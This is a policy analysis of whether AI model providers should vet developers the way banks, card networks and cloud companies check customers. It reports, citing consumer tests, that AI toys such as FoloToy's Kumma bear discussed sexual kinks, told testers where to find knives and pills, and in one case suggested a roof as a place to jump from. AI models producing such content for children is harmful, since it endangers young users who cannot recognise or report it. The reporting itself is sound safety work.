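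Small banks spend proportionally more on compliance. The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks and estimated that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest in 2018, and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Similar rules for AI would probably also be a greater burden on small providers, and on the small developers who had to answer their questions.

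### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank can refuse a whole group of customers to avoid the work of telling the good ones from the bad. If a money-transfer shop brings in $3,000 a year in fees and costs $5,000 a year to monitor, the bank loses money on it even if the shop is honest. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks along the south-west border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering.

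Governments have sometimes encouraged this. From 2013 to 2017, the Justice Department's Operation Choke Point investigated banks and payment processors that served businesses it thought prone to fraud, such as payday lenders. A bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had earlier published a list of examples of high-risk merchants that included coin dealers, ammunition sellers and Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014 after complaints that banks were using it to decide which firms to drop.

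In 2026 three regulators adopted rules against this kind of pressure. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC describe the rules in a footnote to their joint statement. The three regulators may no longer push a bank to drop a customer over political or religious views, or solely because the customer's lawful business is politically unpopular and might embarrass the bank. The rules restrain the regulators, so a bank can still close an account if it decides on its own that the customer costs too much to monitor.

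Google's ban on products for under-18s is a similar decision. It excludes careful toy makers along with careless ones, so Google doesn't have to tell them apart.

### Banks, card companies and AI providers compared

The card column in the table includes both legal requirements and contract terms. An acquiring bank has the legal duties of a bank, and FinCEN lists a separate anti-money-laundering rule for operators of credit card systems. But the approval process, categories and expulsion list come mostly from the card networks' own rules.

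| | US banks | Card acquirers and networks | AI model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to check customers | Yes, with large penalties | Partly; most merchant rules are contractual | No general duty in the US |
| Identity | The company, its main owners and one person who runs it | The merchant and its owners | Often an email address and a card; more for some models |
| Declared purpose | The bank must understand it | The acquirer assigns a category | Most providers asked PIRG nothing |
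| Visibility of content | Parties, dates and amounts, but rarely the reason | The merchant, its category and the amount, but usually not the item | Prompts and answers, unless the customer's data arrangement prevents it |
| Shared blacklist | Government lists, plus voluntary sharing | MATCH | None; some providers share signs of copying |
| Protection for reporting | Yes, by law | For reports to the government, but not generally for MATCH entries | For reports of child sexual abuse material, but no general equivalent |
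| Appeal | The bank may explain a closure but need not | Usually through the acquirer that made the entry | The provider's own process, often with no deadline |

On appeals, AI providers are no worse than banks, but that is a low standard.

### Knowing the person or knowing the reason

The most important difference between a bank and a model provider is what each can see. Suppose a 78-year-old woman sends $6,000 to an account opened last week. Her bank knows her name, age and usual spending, and it can ask the other bank about the account. It can't hear the phone call in which a man told her that her grandson was in jail and needed bail. If the man used an AI model to write his script, the provider may have all of it and recognise it as fraud. But it may not know who he is, and it doesn't know whom he will call.

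Banks therefore start from the person and try to work out the reason for a payment, while AI providers can start from the text and try to work out who is behind it. Copying a bank's identity checks would help a provider find a fraudster after it had recognised a scam script, but wouldn't help it recognise the script. The checks would also do almost nothing for a child talking to a toy bear, because the passport on file would belong to someone at the toy company.

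Banks face a similar problem when a customer is another bank with its own customers. FinCEN doesn't automatically require the first bank to collect information about the second bank's customers. This is reasonable because the second bank normally has a legal duty to identify them and a regulator that inspects its work. Model providers also leave developers to look after end users, but no inspector checks how well a two-person toy company knows the children who use its toys.

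### What AI providers could borrow

Merchant categories would be the easiest practice to copy. A provider could create a category for products that children are likely to use, and assign it based on the developer's website and system prompt rather than the developer's own description. It could then require more of developers in that category, for example that they name a safety contact and include an age band with each request. Like an acquirer, the provider could occasionally buy the product to check that the category was right.

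Categories can also make it easier to exclude people. In 2022 the international body that maintains the codes approved a code for gun shops, so that banks could tell them from other sports shops. California then required its use, while Florida and Texas restricted it because gun owners feared that banks would use it to track or block lawful sales. An AI model provider could similarly use a category for children's products as a list of customers to drop after a scandal. The provider should publish the requirements for each category in advance, and a developer that meets them should be able to keep its account.

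The facilitator's duties would suit the gateways and resellers that stand between developers and model providers. A gateway could check its developers, take responsibility for their conduct and give the provider the name of each one making a children's product. A developer whose traffic grew large enough would need its own agreement with the provider. Banks can already rely on another institution's identity checks if that institution is under federal supervision and certifies every year that it is still doing them. A gateway could give the same certification, but without a regulator only the provider would test whether it was true.

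A shared list of expelled developers is worth trying if the reasons for listing are narrow. Because providers' rules differ, each entry would need a code showing whether the developer had, for example, produced sexual content for children or merely made a product that Google doesn't allow. Entries should expire, and a developer should be able to see its entry and appeal to someone other than the provider that added it. MATCH mostly lacks independent appeals, which a developer would especially need if several providers refused it at once.

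Suspicious activity reports would be much harder to transfer to AI providers. A bank has to report a payment that is out of character for the customer and that the bank cannot explain. People often ask chatbots out-of-character questions, about poisons after watching a crime drama or about divorce after a bad weekend. Chatbot questions also have no equivalent of the $5,000 threshold that keeps small payments out of bank reports. If providers had to report anything suspicious, and were penalized for missing something but protected when they reported too much, they could send the government millions of secret reports about what people had typed. A duty limited to a few severe and well-defined harms would be easier to defend, and US law already takes that approach to child sexual abuse material.

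Card disputes would be useful too, but they depend on a reversible payment, and the family that bought the bear never paid the model provider. A provider could instead open a complaints line for the public, but a parent would have to find out whose model was in the bear before using it.

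## How cloud companies check their customers

Bramble's maker, like most small firms, probably rents the server its bears connect to from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. US banks must identify a company before opening an account for it, but cloud companies had no similar duty as of 2023, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The US government has been trying to create such a duty since 2021.

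### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies ask new customers for about as little information as model providers do. When the Commerce Department asked the industry about its practices, it learned that companies had no standard set of questions but normally requested an email address and a means of payment.

Cloud companies learn more about a customer once the customer starts using their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on cloud companies' privacy policies and on interviews with six firms about the records they keep.

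| Record | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, card details, network addresses, times of access | Who uses the account, and from where | Often |
| Number and type of machines, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all, because the bill depends on it |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working together on one large job | Partly, but the job will probably run more slowly |
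| Activity of chips and memory, which only some companies record | Whether the job looks like training a model or running one | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The customer's code and data | What the customer is doing | Cloud companies don't normally collect this |

Cloud companies also receive complaints. If a rented server attacks a hospital's computers, the hospital can look up who owns the server's network address and report the attack. The cloud company can then suspend the customer without reading the customer's files.

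Cloud companies have commercial reasons not to read what customers store or run. A shop that competes with Amazon would be unlikely to keep its sales records on Amazon's servers if Amazon's staff could browse them. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies open customers' data without permission only when the law compels them or when they need to keep the machines working. Some also offer confidential computing, which is designed to hide customers' data from the cloud company even while its machines process it.

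The other records can still reveal a lot. A large training job typically keeps thousands of AI chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers trained classifiers on technical records from more than 3,000 jobs to tell ten types of AI model apart, and reached 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs would probably vary more. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

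### The proposed US rule

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The government was worried about hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them, and moved to new servers before anyone could trace them. Some rented through resellers abroad that kept no record of their customers' identities.

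The department asked for comments that September and received 21. On 29 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security published a full proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep records, and make their foreign resellers do the same. If the customer was a company, they would also have to identify its beneficial owners, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The ownership threshold for counting as a beneficial owner was 25%, the same as for banks. Cloud companies would have a year to set this up.

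A company that already had good measures against abuse could apply for an exemption. The Commerce Secretary could also order cloud companies to refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of misusing US servers, or for customers in a country where many people did so.

The proposal also included a requirement from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Cloud companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

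Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because competent hackers know how to get past them. Others expected foreign customers to move to cloud companies outside the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective. A cloud company also has to ask all its customers whether they are foreign, and the ones it most wants to catch will say they are American.

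Nearly three years later, the rule still seems to be only a proposal. The policy tracker AGORA lists it as neither enacted nor finalised, though its copy dates from March 2025. A summary of the department's 2026 regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn, but it covers only rules that affect international trade.

In March 2026 the president extended the national emergency on which the 2021 order rests, so the department could still finish the proposed rule on identity checks. It would probably need another legal basis to require reports on AI training, because Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2026).

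### Remote access to advanced chips

The US government has moved faster on a narrower problem, the remote use of advanced AI chips by Chinese companies. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such use from China and Macau.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule of its own, which took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil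 or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

A data centre in Malaysia can't tell whether it needs a licence until it knows who ultimately owns its large customers. This should push data centres into a form of know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Ownership is easier to establish than the nationality of every individual user, which the government asked Anthropic about in June 2026. A company's parent rarely changes, and a customer renting thousands of chips will expect to be asked who owns it.

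### Know-your-customer checks for the largest AI projects

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies investigate any customer, from any country, that used more than a set amount of computing. The threshold would start at roughly the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have reached it.

A cloud company can work out the amount from its own bills:

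computing available = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Suppose a customer rented 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but ran at 40% of that speed on average. The customer could have done about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, over three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The customer may have trained ten small models instead of one large one, but no model trained on those chips can have used more operations than the total.

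The cloud company would get warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the customer crossed it, the company would have to identify the firm, its directors and its owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would tell the government about customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those whose funding it couldn't trace. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because a cloud company can switch off a rented chip at any time, which isn't possible once a chip has been shipped to China.

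A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a project among several cloud companies or hiding behind shell companies. Cloud companies could share information to catch this, though US competition law may limit what they can exchange. Egan and Heim also concede that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, including some that could help design chemical weapons.

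In their 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues went further and proposed four jobs for cloud companies. They would protect AI developers' models from theft, keep records, check what customers said about their projects, and cut off customers who broke the rules. For instance, if a developer claimed to be training only small models, its cloud company could compare the claim with the number of chips working together. The company would keep most of this information to itself and tell the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

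Record-keeping is the easiest of these jobs, because cloud companies already do most of it for billing. Checking is harder because, without seeing a customer's code or data, a cloud company can estimate a model's size but can't tell what it was trained on or whether it passed a safety test. Enforcement is also difficult because some cloud companies would have to enforce rules against themselves or their business partners. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has them to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers in these cases.

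### Why these schemes don't suit API customers

Neither proposal was designed for a company like Bramble's maker. Egan and Heim excluded the running of finished models from their scheme, and Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models. Ansari argues that cloud companies could in principle check API customers too, but would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, instead of a few large customers with long contracts.

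The time needed for checks grows with the number of customers. If a thorough investigation takes ten hours, a cloud company can check 20 AI laboratories in 200 hours. Checking 500,000 developers the same way would take five million hours, or about a year of work for 2,500 people.

The amount of computing an API customer uses is also a poor guide to whether it needs attention. Suppose 100,000 children each ask Bramble 50 questions a day, and each exchange uses 1,000 tokens on a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. The bears would use about 10^21 operations a day and take more than 270 years to reach 10^26, the level at which Biden's order required reports on training. A threshold that high would not flag the toy's maker, even if the toy frightened every one of those children.

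Ansari also considers monitoring API requests a more serious privacy problem than tracking a laboratory's total chip-hours. Chip-hours reveal almost nothing about any individual, but monitoring requests can mean examining what a particular child told her toy bear. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A dispute at Microsoft in 2025 tested how much a cloud company could find out about a customer while keeping its promise not to look at the customer's content. Israel's defence ministry used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and bought AI services such as translation. Employees and outsiders worried that the Israeli military was using this technology to harm people in Gaza.

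Microsoft reviewed the matter itself and hired an outside firm to help. The review included interviews with dozens of employees and a reading of internal documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people or that the ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

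On 6 August *The Guardian* published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency, which Lawfare identifies as Unit 8200, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. On 15 August the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying the new allegations were more precise than the earlier ones.

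Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees about the first results on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that the company had examined its own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the ministry's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian* report, including details of how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some for storage and AI. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and said the review would go on.

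Microsoft could therefore act on business records, even against a government customer. The records couldn't prove whether a large archive in the Netherlands contained phone calls or something else, such as satellite pictures. But a company doesn't need court-standard proof when deciding whether to keep serving a customer, and Microsoft could combine its storage figures with the accounts of the journalists' sources.

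Without *The Guardian*'s sources, Microsoft might well have stopped at its May findings. Its first review had also drawn on documents and interviews, but nobody had yet told the reviewers to look for stored phone calls. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the first article, a delay that also gave the unit time to react. By then the unit had moved its data, according to a later *Guardian* report cited in Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Microsoft couldn't get the recordings back by blocking further use of the services.

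### What a model provider has to read

A model provider has most of the same records as a cloud company, and it also depends on outsiders to learn what happens beyond its machines.

The main difference is that a cloud company can store encrypted files it can't open, whereas a model has to process readable text to answer a question. If Unit 8200 had asked a model to summarise its recordings, the provider's software would have had to process the words of each call. A classifier could then have checked them for signs of mass surveillance, even if no employee ever saw them. It might have missed those signs, because a transcript of an ordinary family phone call looks much the same whoever recorded it.

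If the customer had zero data retention (ZDR), most of this difference would disappear once the model had answered. A provider that heard from a journalist six months later would have little more information than Microsoft had.

Bramble's maker may well keep the parents' email addresses, the child's age and any complaints on a server it rents from a cloud company. The cloud company would then be storing much of the information the model provider lacks, but it has promised not to look at it.

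## Products for children and people in crisis: is it enough to act after harm?

Microsoft restricted the Israeli military's use of its cloud only after journalists had told it what to investigate. OpenAI's best-known action against a toy maker began similarly, after a consumer group bought one of the toy maker's teddy bears and talked to it.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 plush bear made by FoloToy, a company in Singapore. In 2025 the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model through a web page. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear and advertised it as a friend for "both kids and adults", according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

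PIRG tested the bear, Kumma, for its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). In short conversations, Kumma usually gave a little information about a mature subject and then suggested something else. Using GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult.

Many news reports mention the bear's instructions for lighting a match. It gave those numbered steps after the testers had switched it to Mistral Large, a model made by the French company Mistral, so OpenAI would have had no record of the answer.

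The worst conversations on GPT-4o came in tests lasting from ten minutes to an hour. After a tester mentioned sexual kinks, the bear, Kumma, explained several and asked which sounded most fun. In other long conversations it brought up explicit subjects that nobody had raised. The testers were adults who kept asking, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child probably wouldn't ask the questions in the same way. They were surprised by how readily the bear took up one unsuitable subject and went further with it.

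PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. The toy maker at first stopped selling only Kumma, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, but by 19 November it had withdrawn all its AI toys. On 24 November it put them back on sale after what it called a full week of review and testing. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* called the return remarkably quick and noted that the holiday shopping season was approaching.

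### Which model the bear used afterwards

After the bear went back on sale, reporters who checked FoloToy's websites found three different accounts of which AI it used. Landymore saw two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the page where owners choose a model. Gizmodo found a statement that the toys ran on GPT-4o. The news agency AFP found that the bear now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.

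All three could be partly true, since owners could choose a model and FoloToy may have left an old page unchanged. Coze is a tool for building chatbots, so its name alone doesn't show whose model produced the answers. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy replied when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that the ban was still in place, but the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

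Whatever model it used, the Kumma bear had improved when PIRG tested it again in 2026. It now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Bad publicity and a suspension seem to have led FoloToy to make the bear safer, but they are less certain to work on other companies. Alilo's rabbit gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a detailed review after the first.

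### What OpenAI could have seen

If FoloToy had an ordinary account with OpenAI, the abuse monitoring logs would have kept Kumma's GPT-4o conversations, including those with testers, for up to 30 days. The requests probably included a system prompt describing a friendly bear. FoloToy had "Toy" in its name, and its website advertised the model. A classifier can recognise sexual text fairly easily. An adult romance app could produce similar sentences, but in this case there were good clues that a child might be listening.

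*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (Veltman, 2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer using the API. OpenAI has not said that its monitoring flagged FoloToy before PIRG did. The suspension became public a day after PIRG's report, so the report very probably prompted it, though OpenAI may already have been investigating.

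There may also have been little for OpenAI to notice. If few families owned the bear and none had an hour-long conversation about sex with it, the testers' own chats could have been the first serious violations in the logs. Outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers missed the conversations, a flag was waiting for review, or PIRG's tests were the first violations. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date of the first flag on the account and whether a person had looked at it.

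### Tests of other toys

Kumma was the worst of the three toys that PIRG managed to test fully in 2025. Curio's Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, refused most questions about dangerous objects and wouldn't discuss weapons even in a game about Norse warriors. Miko 3, a small robot, retained little from one exchange to the next, which made it less engaging but also made it hard for a tester to steer it gradually toward inappropriate topics. It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a violent video game, and started talking about the game to a user whose age was set to five.

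Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27% of the outputs as unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role play. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) gives the example of Miko 3 suggesting a roof or a window as a place to jump from.

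The organisation's researchers spoke to the toys through accounts with ages set between six and 13. They asked some prepared questions, many on sensitive subjects, and played with the toys more freely. They took the answers from transcripts for Grem and Bondu and from their own recordings for Miko 3. They then judged the answers against the organisation's rules on what suits each age.

The 27% therefore comes from a deliberately difficult test. A child who mostly asks for jokes and animal noises would hear a much lower share of unsuitable answers, though the test doesn't measure how much lower. The results do show that toys whose makers had added protections for children could still fail often when someone looked for weaknesses.

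PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys found the same weakness as in 2025. The protections on the Alilo rabbit and the GoLabs AI Panda became less reliable as conversations went on, and the panda listed ten places to look for knives. In its own tests, NBC News got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*).

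### Koko and people in distress

Adults in distress can find it as hard to complain as children do. Koko, a non-profit, runs an online service where people describe a problem and other users reply with support. In late 2022 it let these helpers use OpenAI's GPT-3 to draft a reply, which they could edit or send unchanged. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way.

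Morris reported that recipients rated the messages written with GPT-3 higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times fell by about half. Koko still withdrew the feature. Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty. Critics objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without proper consent. Morris replied that users had known about the feature and could decline it.

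OpenAI could have seen a request for a kind reply to somebody who felt worthless, and GPT-3's draft, but not whether the helper changed the draft or how the person felt on learning that GPT-3 had drafted it. No classifier would have flagged the problem, because the messages themselves were good. Koko found the problem by listening to its users and ended it.

### Reasons to wait for a violation

Koko's case supports the way providers now work. The developer knows its users, can change the product the same day, and usually has more to lose than the provider if the product is bad. PIRG's results also support it. At least three of the four toys it bought seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models, yet Curio's toy refused questions that FoloToy's answered. Since the toy makers had access to much the same technology, the difference must have come largely from what they did with it.

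Most products will never hurt anybody. If every developer had to wait for approval before launching, the maker of an invoicing tool would lose weeks so that the provider could catch an unsafe AI teddy bear. Small firms would suffer most, because large firms can keep paying their staff while they wait. Some useful products, including ones that help children learn to read or lonely people find company, might never appear.

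Checks before launch also rely heavily on what developers declare, which is often wrong. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Common Sense Media found toys labelled 13+ whose advertisements showed children aged three to eight. A provider that judges a product by its conversations doesn't have to rely on the declared age.

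Finally, even a provider that acts late can act more thoroughly than an ordinary recall. A recall leaves thousands of toys in bedrooms because many parents never hear of it. By closing the toy maker's account, a provider can cut off every bear that depends on its model within minutes, at least until the toy maker connects them to another model.

### Why waiting works badly for these users

Acting after harm depends on somebody finding out about it. In a survey by Common Sense Media, 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33% were unsure. Parents are often in another room, and a four-year-old doesn't know that a toy bear shouldn't explain where to find bleach, and may be pleased with the answer. Someone thinking about suicide may believe they deserved a cruel answer, and is unlikely to look for a way to report it.

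Consumer groups and journalists filled the gap by testing toys at their own expense. PIRG found failures in Kumma in 2025 and the panda in 2026, NBC found them in the cat, and Common Sense Media found them in three other popular toys. The providers' own monitoring had not prevented any of these failures. But these cases can't show how often that monitoring works, because the public might not have heard about faults that OpenAI, Google or another provider found first and dealt with quietly.

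Some harm also cannot be undone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His family is suing OpenAI, which denies causing his death. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own app. If a provider can miss a crisis in its own app, it is even more likely to miss one that reaches it through another company's server.

The argument that review would delay innovation is weaker for these products than for products in general. Campaigners found just over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026. Reviewing 50 toys, or even 500, would be a modest job for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people. The maker of the invoicing tool wouldn't have to wait.

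### How long it takes to find a fault

Suppose Bramble handles 100,000 exchanges a day and 1 answer in 10,000 is unsuitable, which makes ten unsuitable answers a day. If one in 600 of these leads to a complaint that reaches the model provider, the first complaint will take about 60 days to arrive, and by then children will have heard about 600 unsuitable answers.

Now suppose the provider runs a check that catches half of them, and acts after 20 correct flags. It gets five correct flags a day, so it acts after four days, when children have heard roughly 40. This is a large improvement, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 100 false flags a day, so reviewers would have to read about 420 flags to find the 20 correct ones. At ten minutes each, that is 70 hours of review for one toy.

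The provider could also test Bramble before launch. If p is the share of answers that are unsuitable and the provider tests n exchanges, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, a test of 5,000 exchanges has a 39% chance of finding the fault. The provider needs about 30,000 exchanges for a 95% chance, which is less than a third of what the bears handle in a day. The table combines the two approaches and shows the average number of unsuitable answers children hear before the provider acts, assuming the toy maker fully repairs any fault the test finds.

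| Test before launch | Then wait 60 days for a complaint | Then act after 20 correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 40 |
| 5,000 exchanges | About 364 | About 24 |
| 30,000 exchanges | About 30 | About 2 |

After a test of 30,000 exchanges, a provider that relies on complaints will prevent all the harm 19 times out of 20, but 1 time in 20 children will still hear 600 unsuitable answers, which the averages don't show. It therefore makes sense to keep monitoring a toy that has passed the test.

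Tests can be much smaller if they focus on the conversations where toys tend to fail. If 1 in 100 long conversations about a risky subject goes wrong, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This is partly why PIRG could find serious problems with a few testers and a few toys. A provider could test 30,000 short, cheerful exchanges and learn very little.

### OpenAI's early review of applications

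When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, developers needed its approval before they could offer a product built on GPT-3 to the public. The review let OpenAI ask for changes, which some developers refused. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, had built Project December, a service where people could create their own chatbots. One man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI asked Rohrer to add monitoring of users' conversations and other restrictions. He declined because he thought such conversations should be private, so OpenAI ended his access and he switched to other models.

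In late 2022, OpenAI replaced this review with monitoring, which it described as an approach based on outcomes, meaning what products do instead of what developers say they will do. People had to read each application, and the number of developers was growing quickly, so cost and delay probably mattered at least as much as the principle.

That reason is weaker now. In 2022 a thorough test would have needed people to write and judge thousands of conversations. At a minute each, 30,000 exchanges would take someone 500 hours. Today one model can play a curious six-year-old and another can mark the answers, leaving a person to read only the failures. OpenAI also hasn't given up on approval altogether, since it still requires it for a few kinds of customer, such as resellers.

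A review can become outdated, however. In *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, Pendley (2026) warns that a bear bought in November may have changed by February. The toy maker can switch models or rewrite the system prompt overnight, and Kumma's owners could switch models themselves. A provider would notice a new system prompt in the next request and could repeat the test automatically. It would not notice if the toy maker removed its own filter or sent half the conversations to another company.

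### Comparing the remedies

Testing before launch is one of several ways to reduce the dependence on complaints.

| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use | Tells the provider which accounts to watch first | A developer can lie, or misjudge who will use the product |
| Stricter default settings | Protect children when a developer has written poor instructions | Block some adults until the developer changes them |
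| Pre-launch review | Finds common faults before a child meets them | Misses rare faults and later changes |
| Test purchases | Show how the finished product behaves | Work only for products that the provider can find and buy |
| Audits | Show whether promised filters and staff exist | Take time, and rely partly on the developer's records |
| Incident reporting | Brings parents' complaints to the provider | Somebody has to notice the problem first |

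Stricter defaults would make it less attractive for developers to lie about who their products are for. A provider could treat every account as if children might use its product until the developer declares that the product is for adults. A toy maker that said nothing would get the safer settings, and one that wanted to avoid them would have to make a false statement in writing. A sexual health clinic or a publisher of crime novels would have to fill in a form, which is a small burden if the provider processes it the same day. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI requires toy makers to use its safety tools at all.

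Test purchases are probably the best value. The toys sell for $29 to $499 on Amazon, according to Daily Voice, so 50 of them would cost less than $25,000 even at the highest price. The provider would hear what a child hears, including the effects of the toy maker's filters and any other models the toy uses. It might also find toys from companies that aren't on its customer list, as OpenAI could have done with Alilo. A stress-coaching app would cost even less to test, though the testers would need clinicians' advice on how it should answer a suicidal user.

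Audits can check the parts of a product that no conversation reveals, such as whether anyone reads the complaints. Outsiders would learn more if toy makers published the results. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, reports that after two US senators asked several toy companies about their safeguards, a group of experts and organisations urged the companies to release their answers and be more open about safety testing.

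Public incident reports can contain errors. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary attributes Kumma's match-lighting instructions to GPT-4o and describes children receiving them. PIRG's report attributes the instructions to Mistral's model, and the people who received them were adult testers. A provider that relied on the summary might investigate the wrong model. A report sent directly by the toy maker, with the time of the exchange and the model used, would be far more useful. Providers could require one within a few days of any serious complaint.

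Shops can also act as a check, much as banks do when they approve a merchant. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed them to be safe. Within about ten days, Amazon had removed many of the toys and was requiring brands to get approval first (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Unlike a model provider, a shop knows the age on the box and reads the reviews.

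Amazon hasn't explained how it will decide, and Fairplay wants it to publish the process. The removals included toys from Curio and Miko, which had done much better than Kumma in PIRG's first tests, so careful firms lost sales too. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. A toy maker that fails can still sell through its own website, as FoloToy did.

### Monitoring and children's privacy

Most ways of finding faults sooner require someone to examine more of what children say. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services aimed at under-13s to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information, including recordings of a child's voice. A service for the general public has the same duty if it actually knows that a user is under 13. Amended rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, bar them from keeping children's information indefinitely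 and require separate consent to share it with another company unless the service depends on the sharing.

This gives model providers a reason not to ask whether a product is for young children. Knowing the answer may bring legal duties, while a provider that never asks can point to a contract that forbids developers to send children's data. The toy maker would normally be responsible for getting consent either way, but a cautious lawyer at the provider might still prefer not to ask. Regulators could remove this incentive by stating that a provider doesn't take on extra liability just by asking about age to protect children.

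Storing children's data conflicts more directly with the rules. They allow a service to use a recording of a child's voice without consent if it only answers the child's request and then deletes the recording at once. Keeping the recording for 30 days to look for misuse would go beyond that exception. In Common Sense Media's survey, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data at all, while 27% were comfortable with toys saving data if they could view and delete it.

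A provider can protect children fairly well with less data than it usually keeps. The toy maker can turn speech into text and remove names before sending anything, and send an age band instead of a birthday. The provider can check each exchange as it passes and keep only the flagged ones. For Bramble, with about 105 flags a day, it would hold around 3,150 exchanges at any time instead of three million. But the check misses half of the unsuitable answers in this example, and nobody could go back to those later.

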